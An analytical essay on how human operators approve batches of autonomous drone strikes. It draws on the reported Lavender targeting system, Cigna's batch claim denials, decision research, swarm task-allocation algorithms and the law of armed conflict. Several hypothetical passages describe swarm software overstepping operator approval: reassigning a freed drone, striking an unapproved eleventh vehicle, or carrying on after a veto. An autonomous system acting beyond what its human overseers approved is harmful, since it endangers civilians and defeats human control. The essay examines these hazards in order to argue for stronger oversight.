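The best-known account of rapid approval in war is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. It reported that the Israeli army had used software of that name to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza for air strikes. Abraham's six sources, Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war, said the software rated almost everyone there from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people.

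One source, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and dealt with dozens a day. Before a separate estimate of civilian harm, he checked only that the target was a man, on the assumption that the armed groups had no women in their ranks. That check could catch the software's mistake only if the wrong person was a woman, so it would miss a man who had inherited a militant's old phone.

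B. made a separate decision about each of these targets, so his account is evidence that separate decisions don't guarantee scrutiny.

The decision that most resembled a batch approval came earlier and from higher up. According to the sources, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred of the software's targets and found that the software had correctly linked 90% of them to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name, so a single judgement about the sample replaced thousands of judgements about individual people.

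If each of ten targets has an independent 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is about 35% (0.9 to the power of ten). The 90% figure applies only to targets chosen in the same way as the sample. B. said that on days when too few people had a high enough rating, the army attacked at a lower threshold. The people this added would have resembled known militants less closely, so the error rate among them was probably higher.

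Another officer defended the practice, telling Abraham that checking the intelligence was worth an officer's time only for senior commanders, and that in war there was no time to do so for every junior militant. This policy directed scrutiny to where it seemed most useful, but the army allocated it by the target's rank, regardless of how doubtful the identification was. The time saved did not go to the doubtful cases either, since B. described constant pressure to produce more targets.

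The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it is a list of people eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to verify targets independently, and its procedures require them to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually.

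The two accounts may conflict partly because the military describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts at least partially compatible. They still contradict each other on whether the software rated people at all, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the systems. The 20-second figure comes from a single officer, but other testimony makes it plausible that officers looked only briefly. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites an intelligence officer who told Middle East Eye that human review of every target was "not feasible at all".

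Even if the sources are right, the case applies only partly to swarms, because some targets take longer to identify than others. A trained soldier may well recognize a tank in the 7.5 seconds from the farmland example. Nobody can establish in 20 seconds, nearly three times as long, whether a man belongs to an armed group when the evidence is a pattern of phone calls. The truck falls somewhere between the two, since a soldier can see its outline in a moment but could need far longer to find out who owns it and what it carries.

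### Refusing insurance claims in batches

Batch refusals of claims at Cigna, an American health insurer, are a closer match for the single click. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) describes software that compared a patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments Cigna considered suitable for it. When the two didn't match, the software sent the claim to a company doctor for refusal, and doctors signed these refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to refuse fifty claims. According to ProPublica, company documents recorded more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

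Cigna disputed the criticism. It said that the software sped up payment for routine procedures, and that the review took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care.

The doctors weren't dealing with vehicles that might drive away, so the kind of time limit in the formula can't explain the 1.2 seconds. They could have opened the files, but the procedure let them sign without doing so. This is the clearest support for the first half of the worry about bundling, that people skip items when nothing makes them look. It isn't proof, because ProPublica's account doesn't compare these decisions with the same doctors deciding the same claims one at a time. Cigna also saved money with each refusal, so it had a reason to welcome fast work whether the doctors signed in batches or one at a time.

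An operator approving strikes has much stronger reasons to be careful than the doctors did, because a patient can appeal a refusal but nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong truck. Knowing this, she may open every item without being told to. But she also has a deadline, which the doctors didn't.

### What the operator can see only in the whole set

Deciding target by target can also hide errors. Suppose two drones detect the same armoured vehicle from opposite sides of a hedge and the software counts it as two. Both entries look correct when the operator reviews ten targets in ten separate prompts, but on a map the operator can see that two markers almost overlap and avoid sending a second drone.

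Danger to civilians also builds up across strikes. Suppose each of the ten strikes has a 3% chance of harming a civilian, and the operator would reject any strike above 5%. She considers them one at a time and approves all ten. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one strike harms a civilian is about 26%. The order and position of the strikes also matter. Hitting one vehicle at either end of the lane to the farmhouse might be safe, but hitting one at each end could block the family's only way out.

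The joint view can even help with the truck. Its score of 0.70 may look like a fair match on a separate prompt, where the operator has nothing to compare it with, but it stands out in a list below nine scores of 0.95. She can then use the 57 seconds she saved on the tanks to examine the truck. This benefit disappears if the screen shows only an average score, or if an all-or-nothing choice discourages her from acting on what she noticed.

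People also judge a whole plan by criteria that the software leaves out. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which six people planned missions for several drones. The instructions encouraged them to maximize the value of the targets and minimize the time, but participants later confirmed that they had also set their own tolerance for risk and used other measures to choose a plan. Six people are too few to show how common this is. Still, it is useful for a reviewer to consider a plan's overall risk, and she would not have to do so if she were answering ten separate yes-or-no prompts.

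### When to decide together and when one by one

*Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999) examines a more general form of this problem. It distinguishes narrow bracketing, in which people make each choice in isolation, from broad bracketing, in which they consider the combined consequences of several choices. The paper argues that broad bracketing usually leads to better decisions because people can consider how the choices affect one another. Broad bracketing also takes more thought. If an operator can accept or reject each of ten strikes, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and nobody can compare them all in 90 seconds. The paper adds that people tend to bracket choices in the way they receive them, so the designer of an approval screen has considerable influence over whether the operator considers the strikes separately or together.

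People can make better choices when they see the combined outcomes of their decisions. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave 150 people two choices. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite combination is better in both outcomes, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When the researchers showed the combined odds to another 86 people, all of them chose the better option.

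The first group saw both choices together and was told to look at both before answering, but most still missed the better combination. People did better when someone else did the addition for them. For a swarm, this suggests that a list of ten strikes will not by itself reveal their combined danger to the farmhouse, and that the software should calculate and display the total.

The experiment is a weaker guide to strikes than to bets because Tversky and Kahneman gave their participants every relevant fact, and the participants only had to combine them. An operator may not know that the truck belongs to a farmer, and she can't learn this by combining the facts she already has. Research on bracketing therefore supports a joint decision when the facts are settled and the consequences interact, but it gives no reason to skip establishing the facts about each target.

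On this reasoning, the answer depends on what the operator has to judge. Approving the other nine strikes doesn't change whether the truck carries fuel or furniture, so that needs a separate look. But the operator can better judge whether two entries are the same vehicle, which drone should go where, and how much total danger the family faces when she sees all the targets together. Seeing them together can also mislead her about what the truck is. Nine obvious tanks may make it look more suspicious than it is when it merely appears on the same list, although their presence is evidence that it is military if it has driven in convoy with them.

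Some swarm software already assigns drones to targets jointly while a person classifies each target separately. *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hunt, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) presents a search and rescue simulator in which, by default, five drones investigate twelve places where someone may need help. The software assigns the drones to all the places jointly, and a person can overrule the assignments. As each drone approaches a place, its camera picture gets sharper, and the person decides from the picture whether there is a casualty. The paper describes a demonstration that shows this division is practical, but it reports no results from participants, so it doesn't show how well people perform under it.

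The simulator's scoring would need to change before anyone used it for strikes. Hunt and colleagues multiply the number of pictures a person classifies per minute by that person's accuracy. Someone who classifies twelve pictures a minute and gets 80% right scores 9.6, while someone who classifies nine and gets them all right scores 9. One of the faster person's mistakes could be an injured hiker whom the drones leave behind in a rescue, or the truck in the farmland.

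## What happens when the operator objects to only some of the strikes?

Suppose the operator uses the seconds she saved on the tanks to look closely at the truck, and decides against striking it. If the interface offers only "accept all" and "reject all", she must either allow that strike or give up the nine others, which she doesn't object to.

### What an all-or-nothing choice rewards

Some invented numbers show which way this choice pushes her. Let each of the nine armoured vehicles have a probability of 0.98 of being a correct target, and the truck a probability of 0.60. These are chances of being right, not match scores. Score a correct strike +1 and a wrongful one −5. A target with probability p is then worth, on average,

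p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5

Striking each armoured vehicle is worth 0.88, so striking all nine is worth 7.92. Striking the truck is worth −1.4, which lowers the batch's total to 6.52. Rejecting everything is worth zero, so an operator who weighs only the total accepts the batch, including the truck strike, which she would have refused on its own. If she can remove the truck, the total rises to 7.92 and the chance of at least one wrongful strike falls from about 50% to 17%, assuming errors are independent.

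The good targets could outweigh a much worse strike than the one on this truck. Even if the operator knew for certain that the truck belonged to the farmer, striking it would be worth −5 and the batch would still total 2.92. It would take six trucks as doubtful as the first to bring the total below zero.

The penalty of −5 is arbitrary, but the problem appears over a wide range of penalties. Taken by itself, the truck is worth refusing once a wrongful strike counts for more than 1.5 times as much as a correct one, but the whole batch is worth refusing only above about 16 times. An operator whose weighting falls between those figures approves a strike that she would reject by itself. A stricter operator rejects all ten, although the nine armoured vehicles remain worth striking until a wrongful strike counts for 49 times as much as a correct one. More caution doesn't solve the problem, because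 the screen has no option to refuse only the truck. This calculation illustrates an incentive and is not a legal test.

The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, because the same software compares every object with the same stored profiles. Suppose there is a 2% chance that all nine vehicles belong to a friendly unit that also fits the profile for armoured vehicles, and that otherwise all nine are correct targets. Each vehicle still has a 0.98 probability of being a correct target, and the nine are still worth 7.92. But the chance of at least one wrongful strike is now 2% instead of 17%, and if one strike is wrong, all nine are, which would be practically impossible with independent errors.

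Removing the truck does not correct a shared fault of this kind, so the operator would have to stop all the strikes on armoured vehicles. But a shared fault is easier to discover, since a careful look at one vehicle can expose the error in all nine. If the errors are independent, she learns nothing about the other eight by checking one.

### Ways to stop part of a batch

The simplest partial veto removes one target from the list. Planning software has offered something similar for years. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues tested a screen that let the operator change a proposed set of tasks and see the resulting schedule before sending it to the vehicles. If the vehicles lacked the time or fuel for a task the operator added, the software removed it from the plan.

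People who worked with the planner in this way changed about 30% of its plans. They found up to 50% more targets than a person who accepted every plan, but neutralized no more hostile ones. The comparison overstates the human contribution because it includes only the nine of 31 participants who followed the instruction to consider new plans when prompted, and these were also the best performers. Still, it shows that some people can edit a machine's plan under time pressure and improve the search. It is weaker evidence about batches of strikes, because here too operators approved each weapon launch separately.

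An operator can also veto a whole class of targets or type of task. In the MIT experiment on adjustable priorities, operators could switch off the destruction of hostile targets. Clare and colleagues gave most of the priorities that an operator switched off a weight of 0.05, so those priorities still had a small influence on the plan. They gave the destruction of targets a weight of exactly zero, to keep the planner from scheduling strikes without permission. If a swarm treats an objection as a preference and only lowers the weight to 0.05, a drone with no higher-priority task might still set off to strike a target the operator has ruled out.

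An operator can instead forbid strikes within an area, such as inside a line drawn around the farmhouse. This helps when the software lists a vetoed target again as a new one. Suppose she deletes entry ten, the farmer's truck, and five minutes later another drone photographs it from a different side. The truck again scores above the threshold of 0.65, so the software proposes it as entry eleven, and under management by exception the strike proceeds unless she notices and vetoes it again. A veto on the area stops both entries, but it no longer protects the truck once the farmer drives it out of the area. To cover both cases, the software would have to record the vetoed object as well as the area, and treat a doubtful match with that object as the same object.

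If the operator is unsure about the truck, she can approve the other nine strikes and leave the truck for a second decision, or she can hold its drone nearby while the camera picture improves. However, the drone uses up its battery while it waits, and the truck is unlikely to stay where it is after the first nine explosions. In the rescue simulator by Hunt and colleagues, ruling out a location early means the drone doesn't have to fly the rest of the way.

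Sometimes the operator objects only to a combination of strikes. If strikes at both ends of the lane would trap the family in the farmhouse, the operator may want to allow either one but not both. Deleting one works if the software doesn't later put it back. A rule against carrying out both would be safer, because it would still apply if the first strike failed and the swarm looked for a substitute.

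The last form of partial veto is to recall a drone after approval. Armed forces have long had separate orders for stopping fire, which differ in what happens to weapons already in flight. In Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multiservice Brevity Codes* (2002), a list of standard radio terms for US forces, "cease engagement" stopped the firing sequence against one designated target, but guided missiles in flight continued towards it. "Hold fire" was an emergency order that also required the destruction of missiles in flight. A newer edition, Air Land Sea Space Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), is now in use, but the old terms illustrate a choice that designers of every swarm interface have to make. A button marked "stop" can mean that no further drone starts an attack, or that the drones on their way break off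 as well. If an operator expects the second meaning and gets the first, a drone already on its way may attack a target she thinks she has spared.

A recalled weapon also needs somewhere to go. A drone with enough battery can fly back or circle, but a falling bomb will land somewhere. The US Air Force's experimental Golden Horde bombs, which communicate with one another after release, had a failsafe location to hit if they had no other target. For the farmland, somebody would have to choose an empty field before launch and make sure it stays empty.

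### What the freed drone does next

After the veto, the drone assigned to the truck still has a warhead and some battery but no target. It may return, wait, join another drone's approved strike, or take that strike over. It may also look for a new target, but if the operator accepted a list of ten specific objects, nobody has approved that new engagement.

The operator may not notice this third outcome, because the drones in many swarms divide the work among themselves without a central planner. In one family of methods, called max-sum, the drones exchange messages about cost. *Decentralized dynamic task allocation for UAVs with limited communication range* (2018) gives a small example in which two drones could serve the same request, at costs of 1 and 2, and the drone with the lower cost gets it. In this simple form, the method tends to overload the drones closest to a busy area while others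 sit idle. The paper therefore adds a penalty that grows with the number of requests a drone already has. With that penalty, vetoing one task lowers its drone's cost for every other task, which can change several assignments.

The consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) is more like an auction. As *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) describes it, each robot first builds an ordered list of tasks, called a bundle, by repeatedly adding the task that scores best for it. The robots then send their bundles and bids to their neighbours to settle conflicts. In the system that Cummings and colleagues used, the highest bidder got each task, and a bid measured how much the task would improve that vehicle's whole plan. The robots repeat both steps until the assignments stop changing. For four vehicles and ten tasks, this took less than a second.

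Suppose the swarm over the farmland uses such an auction. The drone freed from the truck is closer to the third tank than the drone assigned to that tank, so it bids higher and takes over. The displaced drone now has no target, so it begins to search and detects an eleventh vehicle behind a barn. If the software is allowed to add targets, the operator's attempt to prevent the strike on the truck has led to a strike on an object that wasn't in the batch.

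A less disruptive option is to reset only part of the earlier allocation in each round of bidding, as in the form of CBBA described in *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024). Resetting more of it allows better coordination, but the drones take longer to agree. For a batch of strikes, resetting as little as possible also keeps the plan closer to the one the operator approved.

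The Air Force has tested weapons that can change targets in flight. In February 2021, four Golden Horde bombs identified a target that appeared after release, then assigned themselves to several targets and struck them at coordinated times, according to MilitaryLeak's *US Air Force Research Laboratory Completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb* (2021). The bombs followed rules that people had loaded beforehand, and such bombs don't find targets outside the criteria they are given, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In effect, the people who released them had approved a class of targets. If the operator over the farmland had approved "armoured vehicles in this square" instead of a list, her approval might cover the eleventh vehicle.

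### Three rules for replanning

A designer can rule out unapproved engagements by freezing the plan. The nine remaining drones keep their targets, and the tenth goes home or waits. *Greedy Decentralized Auction-based Task Allocation for Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) uses a more limited freeze, which stops recalculating assignments once the robots are close to their targets, to prevent abrupt changes of course. A complete freeze is easy to understand, but it wastes drones. If the drone assigned to the third tank crashes, the freed drone cannot replace it, even though the operator approved that strike. The operator must also still be able to veto strikes during a freeze, because software that blocks new assignments near the target might also block an order to break off.

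A second rule lets the drones change assignments only within the approved set. In the MIT system, the operator approved a set of tasks, and the vehicles could swap them without asking her again. This keeps the flexibility of a swarm, and in the farmland case the freed drone could replace one that crashed. But the replacement has to find the third tank again, repeating the individuation that the first drone may already have completed. And if the freed drone joins a strike instead of taking it over, it brings a second warhead, which could matter a great deal if the tank is parked near the farmhouse. The approved set should therefore list the targets and limit the number and type of weapons for each.

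The third rule is to seek approval again. Firlej and Taeihagh describe such a provision in the 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons, under which a weapon that can't complete an engagement in line with the operator's intentions should seek further input or end the engagement. In principle this gives the operator the most control, but it takes time and attention. The MIT planner could typically produce a new and supposedly better plan every ten seconds, and the experimenters held most of these plans back. An operator who had to approve every change would face up to six prompts a minute. The 2010 experiment by Cummings and colleagues had already shown that rapid replanning can do harm. The later MIT study found that some tasks may also have to wait for the next approval.

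| Rule | What the truck's drone may do after the veto | Main cost or danger |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the plan | Return, wait or go to a failsafe location | It can't replace a drone that fails |
| Allow changes within the approved set | Take over or join one of the nine approved strikes | The new drone may hit the wrong object, or add explosive force near civilians |
| Seek approval again | Anything the operator approves, including a new target | Frequent prompts leave less time for each decision |

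The rules work better together. The drones could swap targets within the approved set until shortly before impact, up to a fixed number of weapons per target. Any new target would require a new decision. The operator would then see a prompt about the eleventh vehicle but not about every swap between two drones, so she could focus on the questions that only she can answer.

### Strikes that depend on each other

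So far the nine remaining strikes could go ahead without the tenth, but that isn't always possible. Suppose one of the armoured vehicles carries an air defence radar, and the plan is to destroy it first so that the drones can reach the other eight. The operator sees people beside the radar vehicle and vetoes that strike. If each of the other eight drones has a 90% chance of getting through with the radar destroyed and a 50% chance otherwise, the veto reduces the expected number that arrive from 7.2 to 4. Some of the drones that don't arrive will crash in unplanned places with live warheads.

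Before her veto takes effect, the operator should learn which other strikes depend on the one she is vetoing. If she vetoes the strike on the radar, she could cancel the other eight, hold them until another weapon disables the radar, send them by a longer route, or send them as planned and accept the losses. The software can calculate the consequences of each option, but it shouldn't pick one without telling her. It certainly shouldn't send a spare drone to the radar because the plan scores better with the radar destroyed.

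She may also give instructions that can't all be carried out, such as forbidding the radar strike while demanding that the other eight drones attack immediately with no greater risk. The software behind *HECTOR* warns the operator about contradictions like this. If she demands the immediate completion of a task but restricts the only robot capable of it, the warning names the type of constraint and the missions or robots involved. She then has to revise her requests before the system replans.

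The timing of one strike can also depend on another. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2021) reported that in the last Golden Horde test, in May 2021, two bombs hit one location at a coordinated time and two others hit separate targets. If an operator holds one strike in such a group, the software has to either delay the others or let them proceed. *Heterogeneous Multi-robot Task Allocation for Long-Endurance Missions in Dynamic Scenarios* (2024) describes a planner that tries to repair the schedules when one robot runs late, so that the tasks still meet their time and battery limits. When new tasks arrive, the planner may need to replan all the pending ones. After a veto, repairing the schedules is usually better than replanning everything because it changes less of what the operator approved.

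A valid set of targets can become unsafe if the strikes happen in the wrong order. *Dynamic real-time multi-UAV cooperative mission planning method under multiple constraints* (2025) simulates the loss of one of four drones after 50 seconds. Another drone takes over the lost drone's two remaining tasks and inserts them into its own sequence, which disrupts the original order. If such a reassignment moved the radar strike from first to third place, two drones would enter the radar's coverage before it was disabled. A rule that allows changes only within the approved set would permit this reordering unless the approval also fixed the order.

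When some strikes depend on another, the operator may again have to accept or reject them together. Suppose the radar vehicle has only a 0.60 chance of being a correct target, and the other eight strikes are impossible unless it is destroyed. The radar strike is worth −1.4 in the earlier scoring and the other eight are worth 7.04, so the total again favours accepting all nine. No interface can remove this conflict, because it comes from the plan itself. But it affects only the strikes that require the radar to be destroyed, so it doesn't justify including the truck in the same approval. The radar strike doesn't depend on the other eight, so the operator can veto a tank without affecting it, though if she vetoes all eight, she should reconsider whether the radar still needs to be hit.

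### Vetoes that arrive late or not at all

A partial veto protects the truck only if it reaches the right drone in time, which can be hard. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article based on a Wall Street Journal report about Swarmer's software in Ukraine, states that the operator can abort missions but can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, to limit enemy interference.

Suppose the truck's drone is two kilometres away and flies at 25 metres per second, so it will arrive in 80 seconds. It needs three seconds to turn away safely. If the operator presses "veto" just after a transmission, the message is not sent for another minute. To be certain of stopping the strike, she must object within 17 seconds (80 − 60 − 3). A screen that showed her an 80-second countdown would be dangerously misleading. She needs to see how long she has left to veto each strike, which differs from drone to drone.

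According to the same article, the bombers continue to attack until they recognize that the target has been destroyed. One approved engagement can therefore involve several bombs, and a veto that comes too late to stop the first may still stop the second. The software should pass on a veto even after the attack has begun.

A veto may reach some drones but not others. Suppose nine drones receive the veto on the truck, but the tenth, which is flying towards it, is behind a hill and doesn't. The nine update their plans and the operator's screen shows nine strikes, while the tenth drone continues towards the truck. CBBA doesn't guarantee an assignment without conflicts in this case because, according to Cummings and colleagues, the guarantee holds only if the network is strongly connected, meaning that information can travel from any vehicle to any other.

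Letting drones relay messages to each other can help a veto get through. Taranta and colleagues compare networks in which every message passes through a central access point with networks in which vehicles can also communicate directly. In cities, vehicles couldn't always reach the access point. With relaying, a drone still in contact with the operator can pass the veto to a neighbour that has lost contact. The veto should identify the truck and go to every drone, because a veto sent only to drone ten won't stop the strike if drone four has just taken over the truck as its target.

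Software can also react too quickly when a drone loses contact. If the connection drops for two seconds and the swarm assumes the drone has crashed, another drone may take over its target, and both may strike. *Mission Planning and Execution in Heterogeneous Teams of Aerial Robots* (2023), about drones that inspect power lines, describes a timer that avoids unnecessary replanning during brief disconnections. The designer of an armed swarm would have to choose the waiting time carefully, because nobody knows during the wait whether the disconnected drone has received the latest veto.

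A drone can receive a veto and still carry out the strike. In the first Golden Horde test, in December 2020, two bombs found a jammer, determined that it wasn't the most important target and jointly selected two others over a working radio link. AFRL (2021) reported that, because of a mistake in loading the software, the new target locations never reached the navigation system, and the bombs hit the failsafe location. A veto could likewise reach a drone's radio but not its navigation system. If the interface showed "veto received" as soon as the radio got the message, it would reassure the operator while the drone continued towards the truck. It should show the strike as active until the drone confirms that it has changed course.

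When no confirmation comes, the outcome depends on what the designers told the drone to do without contact. The US Department of Defense addressed part of this in a 2012 directive, which required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not to select and engage new targets by themselves if communications failed. That rule would protect the eleventh vehicle behind the barn, because nobody had selected it. It wouldn't protect the truck if the operator had approved the whole batch and then changed her mind, because by then a human had selected the truck as a target. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has replaced that text.

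A stricter design would call off each strike unless the operator sent a new signal shortly before it. The truck would then be spared if no signal arrived. But an enemy with a jammer could also stop all ten strikes, which is why companies advertise drones that finish their task alone. The designer can instead set different rules for different targets. The drones sent against nine clearly identified tanks might continue for a short time after losing contact, while any drone sent to a doubtful target such as the truck would need a live link until the end.

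## Is a batch of strikes one attack in law, or many?

Whether the operator removes the truck or lets all ten strikes go ahead, a lawyer would judge the result attack by attack, because the main targeting rules in the law of armed conflict apply to attacks. The principle of distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rules on precaution require those who plan or decide on an attack to take steps such as verifying the target. The operator's screen, however, doesn't show where one attack ends and another begins.

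These rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, regards the main targeting rules as customary law as well. Article 49(1) defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". All ten strikes on the farmland fit that definition, but it includes no rule for counting them as one attack or several.

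Whether the strikes are one attack or many affects how much a single approval can cover. If the ten strikes are one attack, a commander might weigh deaths in the farmhouse against the value of destroying all ten targets, but if each strike is a separate attack, those deaths are weighed against the value of destroying the truck alone. A new attack also needs a new legal judgement, while continuing an existing one may not.

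### Ten attacks from one click

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that first appeared in October 2025, defines an attack most narrowly. It counts each instance in which an autonomous weapon selects and engages a specific person or object as an attack, even if the weapon strikes that object several times at once. Two drones hitting one tank would count as one attack, and ten drones hitting ten vehicles would count as ten.

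The ICRC dates an attack from the weapon's activation, after which the weapon needs no further human action to select and engage targets. On that view, ten strikes by drones activated together all begin at the same moment. The ICRC reasons that people must make the legal assessments, and that with such weapons they can make them only before activation. It also points to a 1996 protocol on mines, under which several rules that normally govern attacks apply when someone lays a mine.

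On this view, one human act can start many attacks, so the ICRC can count ten strikes as ten attacks without requiring ten separate approvals. But the user must make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. Suppose the operator approves "military vehicles in this square" from noon until six. If the weapon strikes a truck that arrives at four, that attack legally began at noon, and by then she must have allowed for the chance that a farmer would drive something similar. In a similar example from the ICRC, a weapon meant to hit utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

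The ICRC's analysis directly covers only some kinds of batch. It excludes weapons that merely lock on to targets a human has already defined, which is roughly what happens when an operator accepts a list of ten specific vehicles. It does cover approval of a class of targets and, most likely, a list that goes ahead because nobody vetoed it. Still, the ICRC's basic reason for judging strikes one by one is that each is an act of violence, and this applies equally to strikes from an accepted list.

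### The argument for a larger attack

The ICRC acknowledges that others define an attack differently. The United States defined it more broadly in a 2019 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, quotes the US argument that the rules address attacks and not the firing of weapons as such. In the US view, a single firing "might only be one part of an 'attack'", and activating a weapon might not be an attack at all.

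This could allow a concerted operation to count as one attack, though the quoted passage doesn't specify how large an attack can be. Article 57 of the Protocol gives the broader reading some support. It requires attackers to verify the "objectives to be attacked", and the plural suggests that one attack can have several targets. Boulanin and colleagues think the existing definitions arguably allow a broad interpretation, but that states still need to clarify its limits.

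They also describe an alternative to the ICRC's starting point, in which an attack begins when it directly endangers a person or object. For the truck, that could be when a drone selects it for a strike, when the software first identifies it as a possible target, or when the swarm starts comparing everything in the square with its stored profiles. Under the first option, the attack would start at four o'clock, close to the strike, when a human would have the most recent information. But if nobody is watching the screen at four, the attack would begin with no human there to assess it. The ICRC avoids this problem by treating activation as the start.

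Another argument for relying on earlier approval comes from *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog. According to the post, an autonomous weapon carries out a decision process that humans specified earlier, so the decision to start an individual attack remains human. This reasonably answers the claim that the machine has taken over the decision, but it doesn't show that the humans knew enough when they made it. For example, the person who chose the match threshold of 0.65 used on the farmland had never seen the truck.

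### Control over individual attacks

Article 36, a British disarmament group named after the Protocol's article on the legal review of new weapons, most strongly opposes a broad reading. Its head, Richard Moyes, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 and applied it to "individual attacks", according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law.

The group Article 36 (2016) argues that a human must make a legal judgement about each attack and be able to act on it in time, so a machine may not proceed from one attack to the next without a human judgement on each. It reasons that only humans can owe legal duties, and Article 57 of the Protocol places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". An attack must also be directed at a specific military objective, and whether an object qualifies depends on the circumstances at the time.

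*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2021), written for a UN meeting in April 2016, places meaningful human control at the tactical level, where soldiers carry out particular attacks. A general's approval of a whole operation would not be enough. Roff and Moyes fear that autonomous weapons will stretch the meaning of "attack", because such weapons can strike widely scattered objects of the same class. An operator who approves strikes in one field can know that there is a farmhouse in it, but she would know very little about where the drones might strike if one attack could cover every armoured vehicle in a province for a week.

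Article 36 adds that a large operation could look acceptable in total while containing strikes that would be unlawful by themselves. It also warns about legal reviews, in which states test new weapons against the existing rules. A weapon will pass more easily if its abilities have already widened what counts as an attack.

The worry is well founded for class approvals and mission goals, since Article 49(1) sets no limit on an attack's area or duration. The argument is weaker as a claim about what the law already requires, because the Protocol doesn't mention human control and Article 36 has to infer it from rules written for people. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states and experts think the law mainly regulates effects, and on that view any combination of humans and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful.

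The call for control over individual attacks also doesn't settle whether the strikes on the farmland are one attack or many. Both Roff and Moyes and Article 36 accept that one attack can involve several uses of force against several objects. Strikes on nine armoured vehicles of one unit, in one field and within one minute, could well be a single attack, while strikes on ten unrelated vehicles spread over a district probably could not. Neither paper says where between these cases a group of strikes becomes too large to be one attack. In a 2019 paper on target profiles, Article 36 conceded that a fixed limit on the number of strikes in an attack would perhaps have to be arbitrary. It preferred a general duty on commanders to understand and control that number.

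In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini look at the human's role instead of counting attacks. They rank human control on five levels and propose the top two as the default for new rules, where a person either selects the targets or chooses from a program's suggestions. Batch approval by consent fits the third level, where a program selects the targets and a human approves them, and approval by exception fits the fourth. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat swarming as a reason to insist on the top two levels. They would accept the third when humans have already chosen the targets during planning. That would cover a list like NATO's, but not ten objects that a swarm has just found.

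### Two deaths and ten targets

How many strikes count as one attack matters most for proportionality. Ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that military advantage must be assessed from the attack "as a whole", and the ICRC cites the US military's law of war manual for the same position. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as those on the parts of one composite military objective, but says the whole must be a finite event with defined limits. The advantage must also be concrete and direct, so a commander can't count a speculative contribution to winning the war.

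Suppose the ten targets on the farmland form one air defence system. One of the nine armoured vehicles carries the radar, the other eight carry missiles, and the truck carries the generator that powers the radar. Staff expect the strike on the truck to kill two people in the farmhouse, and the other nine strikes to cause no civilian harm. Destroying a generator is a small gain to weigh against two lives, but disabling the radar so that aircraft can pass safely is a much larger one.

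How much striking the truck contributes depends on the other strikes. Suppose the direct strike on the radar vehicle and the strike on the truck each have a 90% chance of success, independently of each other. Striking both raises the chance of silencing the radar from 90% to 99%. If trees shelter the radar vehicle and the direct strike has only a 50% chance, also striking the truck raises the chance from 50% to 95%. Two deaths might be excessive for a gain of nine percentage points but not for a gain of forty-five, although the law gives no formula for weighing deaths against percentage points.

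The states' phrase could support weighing the two deaths against the destruction of the entire system. The ICRC's formula is stricter. In its example, a force sends autonomous weapons against enemy radars as part of a larger attack on an air defence system, and it may count the advantage that each strike offers, seen in the light of the whole attack. This is the better test for a batch, because the looser one would count what the other nine strikes achieve without the truck strike as part of the truck strike's advantage.

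Now suppose the targets are unrelated. The armoured vehicles belong to several units that happen to be crossing the same area, and the truck is taking fuel to a base elsewhere. The ICRC would then require a separate assessment for each strike, so the two deaths would be weighed only against the loss of one load of fuel. Approving the strikes together makes no difference. If it did, software could make a disproportionate strike lawful by adding nine tanks to the list, much as the all-or-nothing button made a doubtful strike look worthwhile.

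The original farmland case lies between these two. The truck may carry fuel for the nine vehicles, but if the other nine strikes succeed, none of those vehicles will be left to use it. Considering the attack as a whole therefore lowers the truck's value.

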